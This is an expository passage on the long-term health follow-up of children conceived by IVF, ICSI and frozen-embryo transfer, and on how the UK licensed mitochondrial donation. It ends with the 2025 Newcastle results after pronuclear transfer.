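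Unlike the Oldham team, the Brussels clinic began follow-up at the same time as the treatment. Doctors asked couples to accept genetic counselling, chromosome tests in pregnancy and regular examinations of the child by a paediatrician. By 1999 the programme had data on 2,889 children conceived by ICSI and 2,995 by conventional IVF. Major malformations were about equally common, at 3.4 per cent after ICSI and 3.8 per cent after IVF. Tests found chromosome abnormalities in about 3 per cent of the ICSI fetuses tested, more than the doctors expected, and some of these came from the father.

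The result about fertility took much longer. Engineering Evil's *Men born to in vitro fertilization likely to be infertile themselves* (2016), a repost of a press release from the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, reports on 54 men aged 18 to 22, the world's oldest group conceived by ICSI because their fathers were infertile. Their median sperm concentration was roughly half that of naturally conceived men of the same age. Researchers could not have measured this before the men reached puberty.

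The repost's headline goes too far, because a low sperm count makes conception harder but does not rule it out. The most likely explanation is that the sons inherited the problem from their fathers, but studying these men cannot show whether ICSI contributed. That would require studying men conceived by ICSI whose fathers had normal sperm. There will soon be many of them, because many clinics now use ICSI even when the man is fertile.

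### How many children a study needs

Fisher and colleagues cite a 2005 review of 25 studies that put the risk of birth defects 30 to 40 per cent higher after assisted conception. If 3 in 100 naturally conceived children have a major defect, an increase of a third makes it 4 in 100. Suppose researchers compare equal groups of IVF children and other children. They accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The number of children they need in each group is then approximately

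n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. With p₁ = 0.03 and p₂ = 0.04, the bracket is 0.0291 + 0.0384 = 0.0675, and the squared difference is 0.0001. The answer is about 5,300 IVF children and as many others. If a national register already gives the ordinary rate accurately, the researchers need only the IVF children, and fewer of them.

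| Rise to detect | IVF children, with an equal comparison group | IVF children, if the ordinary rate is known |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 4 in 100 | about 5,300 | about 2,500 |
| From 1 to 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 | about 99,000 |

Detecting a doubled rate of the rarer disorder requires studying far more children. Among 99,000 children, researchers would expect ten cases at the ordinary rate and twenty if the rate had doubled.

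The almost 200 children in Melbourne were too few to show even whether IVF raised the risk of major defects. About six would be expected to have one at the normal rate and eight at the higher rate, and chance could easily produce either number. The 1,581 British babies in the 1990 report were also too few. The Brussels programme had just enough ICSI children to compare with a known rate. But a paediatrician who examines every child closely will find defects that a birth register misses, and this alone can make a new method look dangerous.

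To look for a link between IVF and a very rare disorder, doctors usually start with children who have the disorder and ask how they were conceived. They came to suspect a link between assisted conception and Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome in this way, because more of the affected children than expected had been conceived by IVF. The syndrome causes overgrowth, raises the risk of childhood tumours and affects roughly one child in 10,000. This method can detect a link with a few hundred patients, but it does not by itself show how likely an IVF child is to have the disorder, and it works only if somebody already has a particular disorder in mind.

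### Why infertile parents complicate the comparison

James Schlesselman wanted the Ethics Advisory Board to take infertility into account, which may itself affect a pregnancy or pass to the child. Couples who use IVF are also older on average. Almost thirty years after the Board's report, Fisher and colleagues wrote that researchers generally attributed the poorer birth outcomes of single IVF babies to the parents' age and infertility, but could not rule out the technology as a cause.

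Comparing one treatment with another, such as ICSI with conventional IVF, partly controls for parental infertility because all the parents sought help, but it cannot detect a harm that both treatments cause. Researchers can also compare IVF children with the children of couples who took a long time to conceive without treatment, if they can find such couples.

A sibling study compares children of the same mother, one conceived with treatment and one without, so most parental factors are the same for both. Norwegian researchers did one in 2008 with 2,546 women. In the whole population, single babies conceived by assisted reproduction weighed 25 grams less on average than others, after adjustment for factors such as the mother's age. Between siblings the difference was 9 grams, which could easily have been due to chance. Most of the small gap in the population therefore seems to have come from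 differences between the mothers.

Such families are not rare. At least six of the ten mothers interviewed in Melbourne also had a naturally conceived child, and one saw no difference in health between her two daughters. But couples who conceive once without help may have milder fertility problems than couples who never do, so sibling results may not apply to the most infertile couples. Birth order can also skew the comparison, because the mother is older at the second birth and first babies tend to be smaller. Sibling studies are usually too small to detect differences in rare diseases.

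Experiments on mice can separate the effects of IVF from those of parental infertility, because the parents are fertile and nearly identical. For *Modest increase in the de novo single nucleotide mutation rate* (2025), researchers put mice of one inbred strain through the usual sequence of hormone stimulation, IVF, embryo culture and transfer, then sequenced the genomes of 12 of the young and of 16 naturally conceived mice. The IVF mice had about 30 per cent more new single-letter mutations, although with so few animals the true figure could be anywhere from 4.5 to 56 per cent. Bartolomei (2026), in *Mouse offspring conceived by in vitro fertilization exhibit accelerated reproductive aging*, reports that the ovaries of IVF mice fail early. Mice may not be a good guide to children, however.

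### What the evidence shows now

The clearest harm came from putting several embryos into the womb at once. Twins and triplets are more often premature and small, which brings further risks. Clinics could act on this without understanding embryo culture, and many now transfer a single embryo. *Children conceived through infertility treatments may have similar growth* (Liu, 2026) summarises a study in which the children grew much like others once the researchers accounted for multiple births.

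Single babies born after IVF still differ a little from those conceived naturally. *Impact of embryo transfer strategies on children health outcomes* (2025), a national cohort study from Taiwan, found that every assisted method was associated with higher odds of preterm labour, and that babies from frozen embryos were more often unusually large. Their size is probably related to freezing or to the hormones that prepare the womb, since Nordic researchers have found that babies from frozen embryos are also heavier than their naturally conceived siblings.

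**Heart and blood vessels.** In Nordic registers, about 18 of every 1,000 children born after assisted conception have a heart defect, compared with about 12 of every 1,000 other children. Twins account for part of the gap. The evidence on blood vessels is less consistent. In 2012 Urs Scherrer's group in Bern examined 65 healthy children conceived by assisted reproduction. After blood flow was briefly interrupted, an artery in the arm widened about a quarter less in these children than in others. Their naturally conceived siblings had normal arteries, which suggests that the treatment was the cause. But a 2023 study that pooled birth cohorts from several countries found that blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar were much the same in about 650 people conceived this way as in everyone else. The Bern result may reflect an early change that has not yet affected those measures, or it may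 be a chance finding in a small sample.

*Does the risk of neurodevelopment disorders in children differ* (2025) pooled seven cohorts and found autism 36 per cent more common after ICSI than after conventional IVF, with a plausible range of 5 to 75 per cent. If 10 in 1,000 children conceived by conventional IVF were autistic, that would mean about 14 in 1,000 after ICSI. The review rated the evidence as low in certainty, and fathers who need ICSI may differ from other fathers in ways that affect the result. Psychiatric News' *Assisted Reproduction Using Frozen Embryos* (2026) describes a study that found no general increase in neurodevelopmental disorders after frozen embryo transfer compared with fresh transfer.

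The result on cancer is the most disputed. In 2026, Danish researchers published a study in *JAMA* of more than a million children. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Beobachtungsstudie* (2026), cancer was most frequent after frozen transfer and ICSI, but the absolute risk was low. Live Well News' *Frozen embryo transfer linked to twice the childhood cancer rate* (2026) reports about 41 cases a year per 100,000 children after frozen transfer, against 18 among children whose parents had no fertility treatment. If those rates held for eighteen years, about 7 in 1,000 children would develop cancer after frozen transfer and about 3 in 1,000 without treatment. The rate after ICSI was about 50 per cent higher than without treatment, and conventional IVF showed no rise.

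An earlier Nordic cohort study had similar results. Sargisian, Lannering and colleagues (2022), in *Cancer in children born after frozen-thawed embryo transfer*, compared 171,774 children born after assisted reproduction with 7.8 million others. They found a higher rate of cancer after frozen transfer but no increase for assisted reproduction as a whole. Their data included Danish births, so the newer study is not an independent confirmation.

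Worldwide figures are more reassuring. *Assisted Reproductive Technology and Risk of Childhood Cancer* combined eleven cohorts and found practically the same risk after frozen as after fresh transfer, a ratio of 0.99 with a range of 0.86 to 1.14. *Cumulative temporal association between assisted reproductive technology and childhood cancer* (2025) reports 1,789 cancers among 1,091,652 children born after assisted reproduction, or 164 per 100,000, and 46,573 among 28,612,981 other children, or 163 per 100,000. This comparison slightly understates the risk for IVF children, because they tend to be younger when a study ends and have had less time to fall ill. Still, the similar rates make a large added risk across all methods unlikely. It remains unclear whether freezing adds a risk of its own, and the question matters more every year because clinics now freeze most embryos before transfer.

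**New mutations.** Every child has some 60 or 70 mutations that neither parent carries outside the egg or sperm. Chinese researchers who sequenced 365 families in 2021 found between four and five more in children conceived by assisted reproduction, most of them from the father. This is roughly the effect of a father being three years older, since each year of his age adds one or two. A Dutch pilot study of 53 children found no difference. *Large-Scale Genome Study Maps de Novo Mutations Linked to Parental Age* (GMJ News, 2026) reports that in the largest study so far, of 7,851 families, both the father's age and assisted reproduction affected new mutations. *ICSI and ovarian stimulation linked to different patterns in children's DNA* (Delange, 2026) adds that the pattern differed between procedures. Most new mutations have no noticeable effect, so a few more should rarely affect a child's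 health.

None of these findings comes near the damage Leon Kass and Paul Ramsey feared. An IVF child probably faces a somewhat higher risk of several uncommon problems but is very likely to be healthy. The oldest people conceived by IVF are not yet fifty, so nobody has data on their health in old age.

### Being studied because of how one was conceived

The people who could answer these questions did not volunteer for the treatment, and most are healthy. Follow-up mainly helps children conceived later, but it can also help the people examined. A man who learns that he has a low sperm count, for example, may decide to start a family sooner. One Melbourne mother wanted follow-up for her children's sake, "to know if something was picked up, that you would find out". Researchers who accept that reason must be ready to tell people what they find, including conditions that nobody can treat.

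The burden on the children depends on the study's design. The young men in the ICSI study had to provide semen samples. Registry researchers need nothing from the family, because they link birth records to cancer registers by identity numbers. This method also includes people who would never answer a letter, and those who do not know how they were conceived. But the children have little say, because Nordic researchers generally do not need each person's consent for such work. A young Dane who began as a frozen embryo may first learn of the study from a newspaper report of its cancer figures.

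Follow-up can also make a person feel like a specimen. One of the Melbourne children told his mother that people sometimes made him feel "a little bit of a freak". Comparison groups help a little, since researchers can then invite both IVF-conceived people and others.

It is harder for follow-up studies to avoid revealing a secret. One young woman in Melbourne pointed out that somebody might open a survey about IVF without having been told how they were conceived. Her own parents had told her about the donor a few days after her twenty-first birthday party. She was shocked, although she had half suspected something, and she concluded that "Dad is my Dad". Her father had feared losing her. Parents, not a research team, should choose when to tell their child. Genetic studies make this harder, because sequencing a child and both parents can show whether a donor was involved.

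Researchers who approach the mother first, as Fisher and colleagues did, avoid revealing the IVF conception to a child who may not know of it, but they let a parent refuse on behalf of an adult. Writing directly to the adult child respects that person's right to decide but may reveal what the parents kept secret. Clinics can avoid much of this conflict by asking parents before treatment for permission to stay in touch, advising them to tell the child early, and asking the child for permission at adulthood.

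The children must keep the right to refuse follow-up, even though every refusal weakens the evidence. They had no part in the decision to use an untried method, so it would be odd to hold them to a lifetime of examinations because of it. Researchers therefore have to enrol enough families at the start to be able to lose some. The Newcastle team had the chance to enrol the first children born after mitochondrial donation from the start, but there were far too few of them for the calculations above.

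## How the United Kingdom licensed mitochondrial donation

Parliament did not pass a law on IVF until twelve years after Louise Brown's birth. In 1982 the government set up a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing scientists to study human embryos for up to fourteen days after fertilisation, the limit the US Ethics Advisory Board had also chosen. Craven and colleagues note that the committee would also have let scientists create embryos for research from donated eggs, partly because studies confined to spare embryos would be less valid.

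For some years clinics accepted oversight from a voluntary licensing body. Parliament then based the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 on the Warnock report, and the HFEA began work in 1991. The HFEA was the first regulator of its kind in the world, according to its briefing for peers, *House of Lords debate* (2026).

The permission to create embryos for research later proved important for mitochondrial donation. The Newcastle team obtained a research licence in 2005 and began with abnormally fertilised embryos that IVF clinics would have discarded. The transfer worked in these embryos, but normal embryos survived it poorly, because they develop faster and it came too close to their first cell division. The team had to create normal embryos to discover this, and solved the problem by doing the transfer sooner after fertilisation. In 1979 Roger Short had asked for this kind of evidence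 about IVF, from human embryos that nobody would place in a womb. Because of the fourteen-day limit, such studies still could not show how a fetus or a child would develop.

### An exception written before the technique was ready

Parliament revised the Act in 2008. Under the revised Act, a clinic may place only "permitted" eggs and embryos in a woman, which rules out cloned embryos and any egg or embryo whose DNA has been altered. This would have made mitochondrial donation illegal, but Parliament also let ministers make regulations, subject to a vote in both Houses, permitting eggs and embryos treated to prevent serious mitochondrial disease.

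The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008) also point out that the 1990 Act assumed that only one woman's egg goes into making a child. Parliament therefore added a second power to adapt the Act's other provisions to mitochondrial donation. Nobody was ready to treat a patient in 2008. Parliament had agreed that an exception might be justified for this one purpose, and left the decision on safety for later.

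### Four reviews and two votes

In 2011 the government asked the HFEA whether the techniques were safe and effective. The HFEA convened a panel of scientists and doctors, which reported that year and again in 2013, 2014 and 2016. From 2012 the HFEA also consulted the public on the ethics. Craven and colleagues report that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, concluded that either technique would be ethical to use.

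In its third review, the panel described the techniques as "not unsafe" for a "specific and defined group of patients". The double negative was accurate, and perhaps deliberate, because the panel had found no evidence of danger, which is weaker than evidence of safety. Medical Xpress (2014) nevertheless opened its report by saying that the HFEA had found the techniques safe.

The government's *Mitochondrial donation consultation*, which set out draft regulations in February 2014, also gave the public a misleading estimate that 1 in 200 children are born with some kind of mtDNA disorder. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate at 1 in 5,000. The government's figure probably counts everyone who carries a potentially harmful variant, most of whom never become ill.

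MPs approved the Regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015) records that on 24 February the Lords voted 280 to 48 against an amendment by Lord Deben that would have blocked the Regulations. Families with mitochondrial disease had lobbied for the change through a charity, the Lily Foundation, and many watched from the public gallery. Wellcome's *Mitochondrial donation* quotes the minister, Jane Ellison, who called the measure "light at the end of a very dark tunnel" for them. Wellcome, a charitable foundation, had a stake in the result because it funded the Newcastle research and had worked with ministers and regulators on the law.

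The Regulations came into force on 29 October 2015, but the HFEA told clinics to wait for one more review. The panel still wanted two sets of experiments, one testing maternal spindle transfer in human eggs that were then fertilised in the ordinary way, and one comparing normal embryos after pronuclear transfer with embryos conceived by ICSI. It called pronuclear transfer in monkeys "not critical or mandatory", whereas the Medical Research Council's referees had wanted primate experiments before IVF in 1971.

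Results available by 2016 showed that less than 1 per cent of an embryo's mtDNA came from the mother after maternal spindle transfer, and less than 2 per cent after pronuclear transfer. Embryos made by pronuclear transfer showed no detectable rise in chromosome errors. But three laboratories had grown stem cells from embryos, and in 5 of their 31 cell lines the mother's mtDNA increased again, in some cases to nearly all of the total. The panel concluded in the HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016) that it could not rule out the same increase in a child.

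The panel still recommended going ahead "cautiously", at first only for women whose eggs were likely to contain so much of the harmful variant that PGT would probably fail. "Research cannot answer every question before a new treatment is offered", it wrote, and can only reduce the risk. Leon Kass had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact in 1971. The panel had one advantage over Edwards and Steptoe, whose infertile patients had no particular disease to avoid passing on. A Newcastle patient who conceived without help would pass on her variant, so even an imperfect technique could be expected to do better.

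That comparison is between two different children, the one the clinic might help create and the one the couple might conceive at home. It also leaves out the couple's safest option, since a child from a donor's egg would face neither the risk of the mother's disease nor the risk of the transfer.

Two weeks after the panel reported, in December 2016, the HFEA invited applications. It licensed the Newcastle Fertility Centre in March 2017.

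### From the general ban to the individual patient

A woman can have mitochondrial donation in the UK only if several bodies have each given permission.

| Layer | Rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| General ban | No clinic may transfer an egg or embryo whose DNA someone has altered | Parliament, in the Act |
| Technique | Maternal spindle transfer and pronuclear transfer only, with no other alteration | Parliament, in the 2015 Regulations |
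| Clinic | A licence that expressly covers mitochondrial donation | HFEA Licence Committee |
| Practitioner | A named person who has shown the necessary skill | HFEA |
| Patient | A named woman whose risk meets the legal tests | HFEA Statutory Approvals Committee |

*The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) require pronuclear transfer to start from two ordinary embryos made with eggs from two different women. An embryo that has already been through the process does not qualify, so a clinic cannot repeat the transfer to remove more of the mother's mtDNA.

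Because the Regulations permit only the techniques they name, they exclude polar body transfer. This method uses the nuclear DNA in the tiny cells that an egg sheds as it matures, and might carry over less of the mother's mtDNA. The panel saw great promise in it, but however good the evidence becomes, no clinic can offer it until ministers write new regulations and both Houses approve them. The restriction prevents clinics from trying unapproved techniques on future children, but could also deny some children a safer method.

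A clinic needs more than an ordinary IVF licence to carry out mitochondrial donation. It can apply on behalf of individual patients only after the Licence Committee has examined its staff, equipment and premises. The Progress Educational Trust reported in May 2023 that Newcastle still held the only licence for mitochondrial donation. Hyslop and colleagues confirm that an HFEA-licensed practitioner carried out their transfers and that the committee approved each patient.

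### "Particular risk" and "significant risk"

Regulation 5, *Permitted egg*, which covers maternal spindle transfer, sets two tests for a patient. The HFEA must determine that there is "a particular risk" that the named woman's eggs may have abnormalities caused by mtDNA, and "a significant risk" that anyone with those abnormalities will be born with or develop serious mitochondrial disease. The tests for pronuclear transfer are equivalent.

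Both tests concern the disease the child might inherit without the procedure, not what the procedure might do to the child. Parliament left the question of the procedure's safety to the HFEA, which answered it once, for all patients, when it accepted the panel's report. A committee member who doubted the technique could not use either test to refuse a woman who clearly carried a dangerous variant.

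The condition that the couple have no alternative comes from the panel, not the Regulations, and the HFEA applies it in practice. The HFEA (2025) describes the approved patients as having "no other option to have a healthy baby who is genetically related to them". The words "genetically related to them" matter because donor eggs and adoption were open to all of these patients.

The HFEA has evidently accepted a substantial chance of blindness as a "significant" risk, without requiring certainty. Of the 25 women who had eggs collected for pronuclear transfer, 11 carried a variant that causes Leber hereditary optic neuropathy. People with this condition lose most of their central vision, often as young adults. Women who carry the variant are usually homoplasmic and pass it to all their children, but many carriers never lose any sight, and men are at greater risk than women. The story of Wilma,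 used to illustrate the non-identity problem, also involves a child who would be blind and whose life would clearly be worth living.

The committee had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025. It approved every application it considered up to 31 October 2021, when the total was 24, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Newcastle's specialists may have put forward only strong cases, as would be natural when a single expert clinic makes all the applications. The tests may also be easy to meet for any woman with a known harmful variant. The approval rate is consistent with both explanations, and either way most of the selection seems to happen in the clinic before the committee sees a case.

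### The welfare of a child who may never exist

Before providing any licensed fertility treatment, a clinic must also take account of the welfare of any child who may be born as a result, and of any other child whom the birth may affect, under section 13 of the 1990 Act. In 2008, Parliament replaced the original Act's reference to the child's need for a father with a need for "supportive parenting". Under the HFEA's guidance, clinics should refuse treatment if they conclude that a child is likely to be at risk of significant harm or neglect.

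The duty is easy to understand for a child who is already alive. A couple may have a daughter with mitochondrial disease who needs care day and night, and a new baby would take up some of her parents' time. She exists whether or not the clinic treats her parents, so its staff can consider how each decision would affect her.

They cannot make the same comparison for the future child, who will not exist if they refuse. A clinic that took the duty to mean doing whatever is best for that child would have a reason to refuse only if it expected the child's life to be not worth living. For some mtDNA diseases this is a real possibility. Doug Turnbull, the neurologist who led the Newcastle research, began it after meeting a woman who had lost six children within 48 hours of birth. But the risk that a child would go blind at twenty, or have unreliable parents, would never be a reason to refuse.

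The HFEA's guidance requires a clinic to refuse treatment if it foresees serious neglect, even though a neglected child usually has a life worth living. The rule therefore cannot rest on the claim that the child would be better off unborn. It makes more sense as a limit on what a professional may knowingly help to bring about, or as a judgement that people who create children should prefer, where they can, those whose lives will go better. A clinic can apply the rule without deciding whether a refusal protects anyone.

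On this reading, the case for offering mitochondrial donation is fairly clear. A couple who are turned away might conceive without treatment and have a child at much greater risk of mitochondrial disease. A clinic that cared about how children fare, whoever they turn out to be, would see that as a reason to treat the couple. The argument is weaker for a couple who would otherwise use a donor's egg.

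Parliament also required fertility clinics only to take account of a future child's welfare, whereas English courts must treat a child's welfare as paramount when deciding where the child should live. The weaker duty suits a choice in which one of the two options is that no child is born, and it lets the parents' wish for a genetically related child carry some weight of its own.

### Testing, follow-up and the donor

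UK rules do not allow a clinic to measure heteroplasmy in an embryo made by pronuclear transfer. Hyslop and colleagues could only estimate by eye how much of the mother's cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus, had moved into these embryos with the nucleus. In the same programme, they removed a cell from each suitable PGT embryo to measure heteroplasmy, and preferred to transfer embryos with less than 30 per cent of the variant.

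The restriction spares an embryo that has just gone through major surgery from losing a cell as well. A low carryover reading might also give false comfort, because reversion can happen later. But a couple with three good embryos cannot choose the one with the least carryover. The Act forbids clinics to prefer an embryo known to have a serious mitochondrial abnormality over one not known to have one, but this does not help if the clinic is not allowed to find out. Parents must rely on prenatal testing, which the panel said clinics should offer in every pregnancy. By then, a bad result leaves them to decide whether to end the pregnancy, which some will not consider.

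Clinics must offer families long-term follow-up, and the panel also advised them to encourage families to join. IVF had no such requirement, and Fisher and colleagues were tracing Melbourne mothers through old telephone directories twenty years later. Newcastle could plan its follow-up before the first birth. According to Wellcome, it uses the family's existing appointments and adds a formal assessment of the child's development at 18 months, and a second assessment at about five years is being considered. An assessment at five would miss mtDNA diseases that first appear in adulthood.

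The woman who gives the healthy egg has almost no legal connection to the child. The *Explanatory Note* to the Regulations sets out the details:

- The donor is not related to the child in law, and cannot apply to become a legal parent on the strength of the donation alone.
- The child can obtain limited information about her, but nothing that identifies her. She can obtain similar information about the child.
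- Children who share a donor have no right to learn of one another, and the Act's provision for checking whether a future spouse is a relative does not extend to mitochondrial donors.
- She can withdraw consent until all the parents' nuclear DNA is inside her egg or embryo, and not after that.

People conceived with an ordinary donor's eggs can learn her name at 18, but the law does not give that right to people born after mitochondrial donation, who may also want to know who made their birth possible. The rule makes little difference in some families because the donor is a relative. Hyslop and colleagues mention three cases in which the egg donor was a blood relative of the father, so the clinic had to fertilise her eggs with another man's sperm before removing the nuclear DNA.

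### Too little evidence, or too much delay

Some critics objected to the project itself. *Note on mitochondrial donation* (2019), from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, correctly notes that the techniques cure nobody and are not aimed at any existing child. This repeats the second step of Kass and Ramsey's argument, that a procedure cannot benefit someone who does not yet exist. It does not settle whether the procedure is wrong. Someone who thinks a couple may accept the ordinary risks of conception on a child's behalf will want to know how much risk the techniques add.

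Other critics thought the evidence was too thin, which was a reasonable view in February 2015. No clinic had yet offered mitochondrial donation to prevent disease, the panel's remaining experiments were unfinished, and the data on reversion in most of the stem cell lines had not been published. Ministers could answer that the vote only made licensing possible and that the HFEA would not license anyone until the evidence came in. The HFEA did wait, and the final review considered both favourable and unfavourable results. But Parliament did not vote again after the stem cell results appeared, so members who had supported the Regulations believing that carryover would stay low had no formal occasion to reconsider.

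The opposite complaint is that caution kept families from having children. As with IVF in the 1970s, this loss fell on the parents. Six years passed between the first review and the Newcastle licence. *Women selected for mitochondrial donation in UK*, from the Progress Educational Trust's BioNews, reported that the first two patients then waited nearly another year for approval, although Wellcome dates the first approvals to 2017. The women who had eggs collected for pronuclear transfer had a median age of 34, and fertility declines quickly from the mid-thirties. A woman who was 34 at the first review was 40 when the clinic got its licence.

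The delay brought useful knowledge. In 2016 the Newcastle team reported that normal embryos needed an earlier transfer. The stem cell studies showed that reversion was possible, which led the panel to restrict the first treatments to women with few alternatives. A licence issued in 2014 would have come before both. The case for the slow pace after 2017 is weaker. BioNews' *HFEA grants first UK licence to carry out mitochondrial donation* reported that the clinic expected to treat up to 25 women a year. At that rate it would have treated more than 200 by mid-2025, but the HFEA had approved 35, or about four a year. Outright refusals cannot explain much of the gap, at least in the early years, when there were none. The causes must be the time each case took, the supply of suitable patients and egg donors, or a forecast that was too optimistic.

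### The law up to December 2026

The 2015 Regulations still govern mitochondrial donation. Parliament last amended the Act itself in 2008, and in June 2026 the HFEA told peers that the way it regulates clinics had not changed since 1990. In 2023 the HFEA proposed reforms, chiefly an explicit duty to protect patients, authority over online fertility companies, and the power to fine clinics. Asked about these proposals in January 2026, the health minister Baroness Merron said the government was "continuing to engage" with the HFEA. A private member's bill from the Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage would have brought online providers under the HFEA, but it did not become law. In July the health department and the HFEA published a new framework agreement on how they work together, but it cannot add to the HFEA's legal powers.

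The House of Lords debated the subject on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, asked for a select committee and a draft bill. She also suggested that ministers be allowed to extend the fourteen-day limit on embryo research by regulation, the same method Parliament had used for mitochondrial donation.

Lord Winston, a pioneer of embryo testing, called the HFEA "no longer fit for purpose" and wanted IVF treated like the rest of medicine. He complained that manufacturers keep secret the recipe for the fluid in which embryos grow, and said his colleagues had found that one brand contained 302 proteins nobody had known were there. If he is right, the UK examines mitochondrial donation patient by patient while tens of thousands of ordinary IVF embryos a year spend their first days in a liquid whose contents the clinics do not know. The HFEA says that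 fewer than 1 per cent of treatment cycles involve an incident, but a slow effect on the children would not count as an incident.

The HFEA cannot fine clinics, so it must choose between milder measures and suspending or removing a licence. Suspension is a severe penalty for any clinic. If Newcastle is still the only one licensed for mitochondrial donation, suspending its licence would also halt the treatment in the UK for women who can wait only a limited time.

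## The Newcastle births after pronuclear transfer

In 2023 the *Guardian* was the first to report UK births after mitochondrial donation. It put the number at up to five children, and the HFEA confirmed the births in answer to a freedom of information request, according to BioNews' *healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK*. Few details of the children's health became public until 16 July 2025, when the Newcastle team published two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Hyslop and colleagues described the laboratory work and the pregnancies, and McFarland and colleagues described the women's care and the children. Seven women had given birth to eight children, four girls and four boys, and an eighth woman was still pregnant.

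Several scientists asked why the results had taken so long. David Thorburn, a mitochondrial researcher in Melbourne quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *First results on babies born with pioneering technology* (2025), cited the pandemic and the difficulty of reporting on so few families without intruding on their privacy. A relative who knows the mother's diagnosis and the child's sex could identify some of the children from the published tables. But other couples were deciding during those two years whether to try the procedure, and they lacked these results.

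### From frozen eggs to an embryo in the womb

Pronuclear transfer needs eggs from two women on the same day, and the embryologist has only a few hours in which to operate.

1. After collection, the laboratory freezes the patient's eggs rapidly, a method called vitrification, and stores them until a donor's eggs are available.
2. On the day the donor's eggs are collected, staff warm a batch of between 3 and 14 of the patient's eggs. They fertilise both women's eggs by ICSI, normally with sperm from the patient's partner.
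3. Eight to thirteen hours later, a normally fertilised egg contains two pronuclei, small sacs that hold the mother's and the father's chromosomes and have not yet merged. The embryologist removes both from the donor's egg.
4. The embryologist then takes the two pronuclei out of the patient's egg, one at a time. Each comes away with a little of the surrounding cytoplasm, which contains some of the patient's mitochondria. This is the carryover.
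5. After briefly exposing the patient's pronuclei to a fusion agent made from the envelope of a virus, the embryologist places them together under the outer coat of the emptied donor egg. They fuse with it, and the egg now has the parents' nuclear DNA and almost entirely the donor's mtDNA.
6. The laboratory grows the embryo for five or six days, then transfers it to the patient's womb or freezes it for later.

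Staff collected 586 eggs from 25 patients and 736 from 25 donors. Only 48.5 per cent of the patients' eggs fertilised normally, compared with 63.8 per cent of the donors' eggs, and three women had no fertilised eggs. Freezing may explain part of the gap, although 325 of the 327 eggs that staff warmed survived. The fertilisation rate also differed between mtDNA variants, so the faulty mitochondria may have hindered fertilisation. If so, maternal spindle transfer might work better for these women, because the sperm would enter an egg that already had healthy mitochondria.

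The embryologists attempted the transfer between 160 pairs of fertilised eggs and succeeded in 127. The next day 122 of the embryos were still intact. They formed blastocysts, the stage reached after five or six days, about as often as embryos in the clinic's preimplantation genetic testing (PGT) programme.

### Twenty-two women, or twenty-five, or nineteen

Doctors had referred 196 women to the Newcastle service, which offers advice on every reproductive option. Nine became pregnant before they got an appointment. Many others came only to find out what was possible, or dropped out for reasons such as poor health or a low supply of eggs. By the time the papers were written, the HFEA had approved all 32 applications for pronuclear transfer it had decided, and four more were pending.

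The number of women "treated" depends on which stage one counts. Of the 32 women, 25 had eggs collected, 22 had eggs injected with sperm (ICSI), 19 had pronuclei transferred, and 18 had an embryo that staff could place in the womb or freeze. The HFEA described all 25 as having undergone pronuclear transfer, although six never reached that step. McFarland and colleagues also gave 25 in their manuscript, but the published abstract of *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (2025) gives 22.

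Newcastle also treated 39 women with PGT over the same programme. Their results are the nearest thing to a comparison group:

| | Pronuclear transfer | PGT |
|---|---|---|
| Women who had ICSI | 22 | 39 |
| Women with an embryo to transfer or freeze | 18 | 31 |
| Embryo transfers to the womb | 40 | 51 |
| Women with a pregnancy confirmed at seven weeks | 8 (36%) | 16 (41%) |
| Transfers that led to a confirmed pregnancy | 20% | 39% |
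| Miscarriages after confirmation | 0 of 8 | 3 of 20 |
| Children born | 8 | 18 |
| Highest heteroplasmy found in a child's blood | 16% (8 tested) | 7% (10 tested) |

Women became pregnant at about the same rate with either method, but each embryo made by pronuclear transfer had roughly half the chance of establishing a pregnancy. More of these embryos implanted just long enough to give a positive pregnancy test and then died. Three of the six women who lost an embryo this way later had a successful pregnancy, two of them with eggs from the same donor. Hyslop and colleagues took this as a sign that neither the patient's own health nor a bad match between the donor's mtDNA and the parents' nuclear DNA readily explains the losses. The procedure itself remains an obvious possible cause.

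In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to two papers on the use of mitochondrial donation*, Joanna Poulton, a mitochondrial geneticist at Oxford, concluded that the results show no clear advantage over PGT for women with a mixture of healthy and faulty mtDNA. The table gives this some support, but the two groups of women were different. The clinic offered pronuclear transfer only where it expected PGT to fail, and it checked this afterwards by measuring the mtDNA left in 67 of the patients' emptied eggs. These came from ten women with heteroplasmy of 67 to 98 per cent. Seven of the ten had no egg below the clinic's preferred limit of 30 per cent, and the other three had one each. With PGT, most of these women would probably have had no embryo to transfer.

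### What the children inherited

All eight children were healthy at birth, with normal weights. The team measured heteroplasmy in their blood and, for all but the twins, in their urine.

| Child | Disease in the family | Mother's highest heteroplasmy in any tissue | Carryover score (1 low, 4 high) | Child's blood at birth | Child's urine at birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | Severe heart muscle disease | 94% | 2 | 16% | 20% |
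| Girl | Blindness | over 97% | 1 | 12% | 13% |
| Girl | Fatal heart muscle disease | over 97% | 2 | 5% | 9% |
| Girl | Blindness | 89% | 2 | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Girl | Blindness | 82% | 1 | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Boy | Fatal heart muscle disease | over 97% | 2 | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Twin boy | Blindness | over 97% | 3 | Undetectable | Not available |
| Twin boy | Blindness | over 97% | 3 | Undetectable | Not available |

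"Undetectable" means below about 3 per cent, the detection limit of the usual test. More sensitive sequencing of three of these children found levels between 0.06 and 0.17 per cent.

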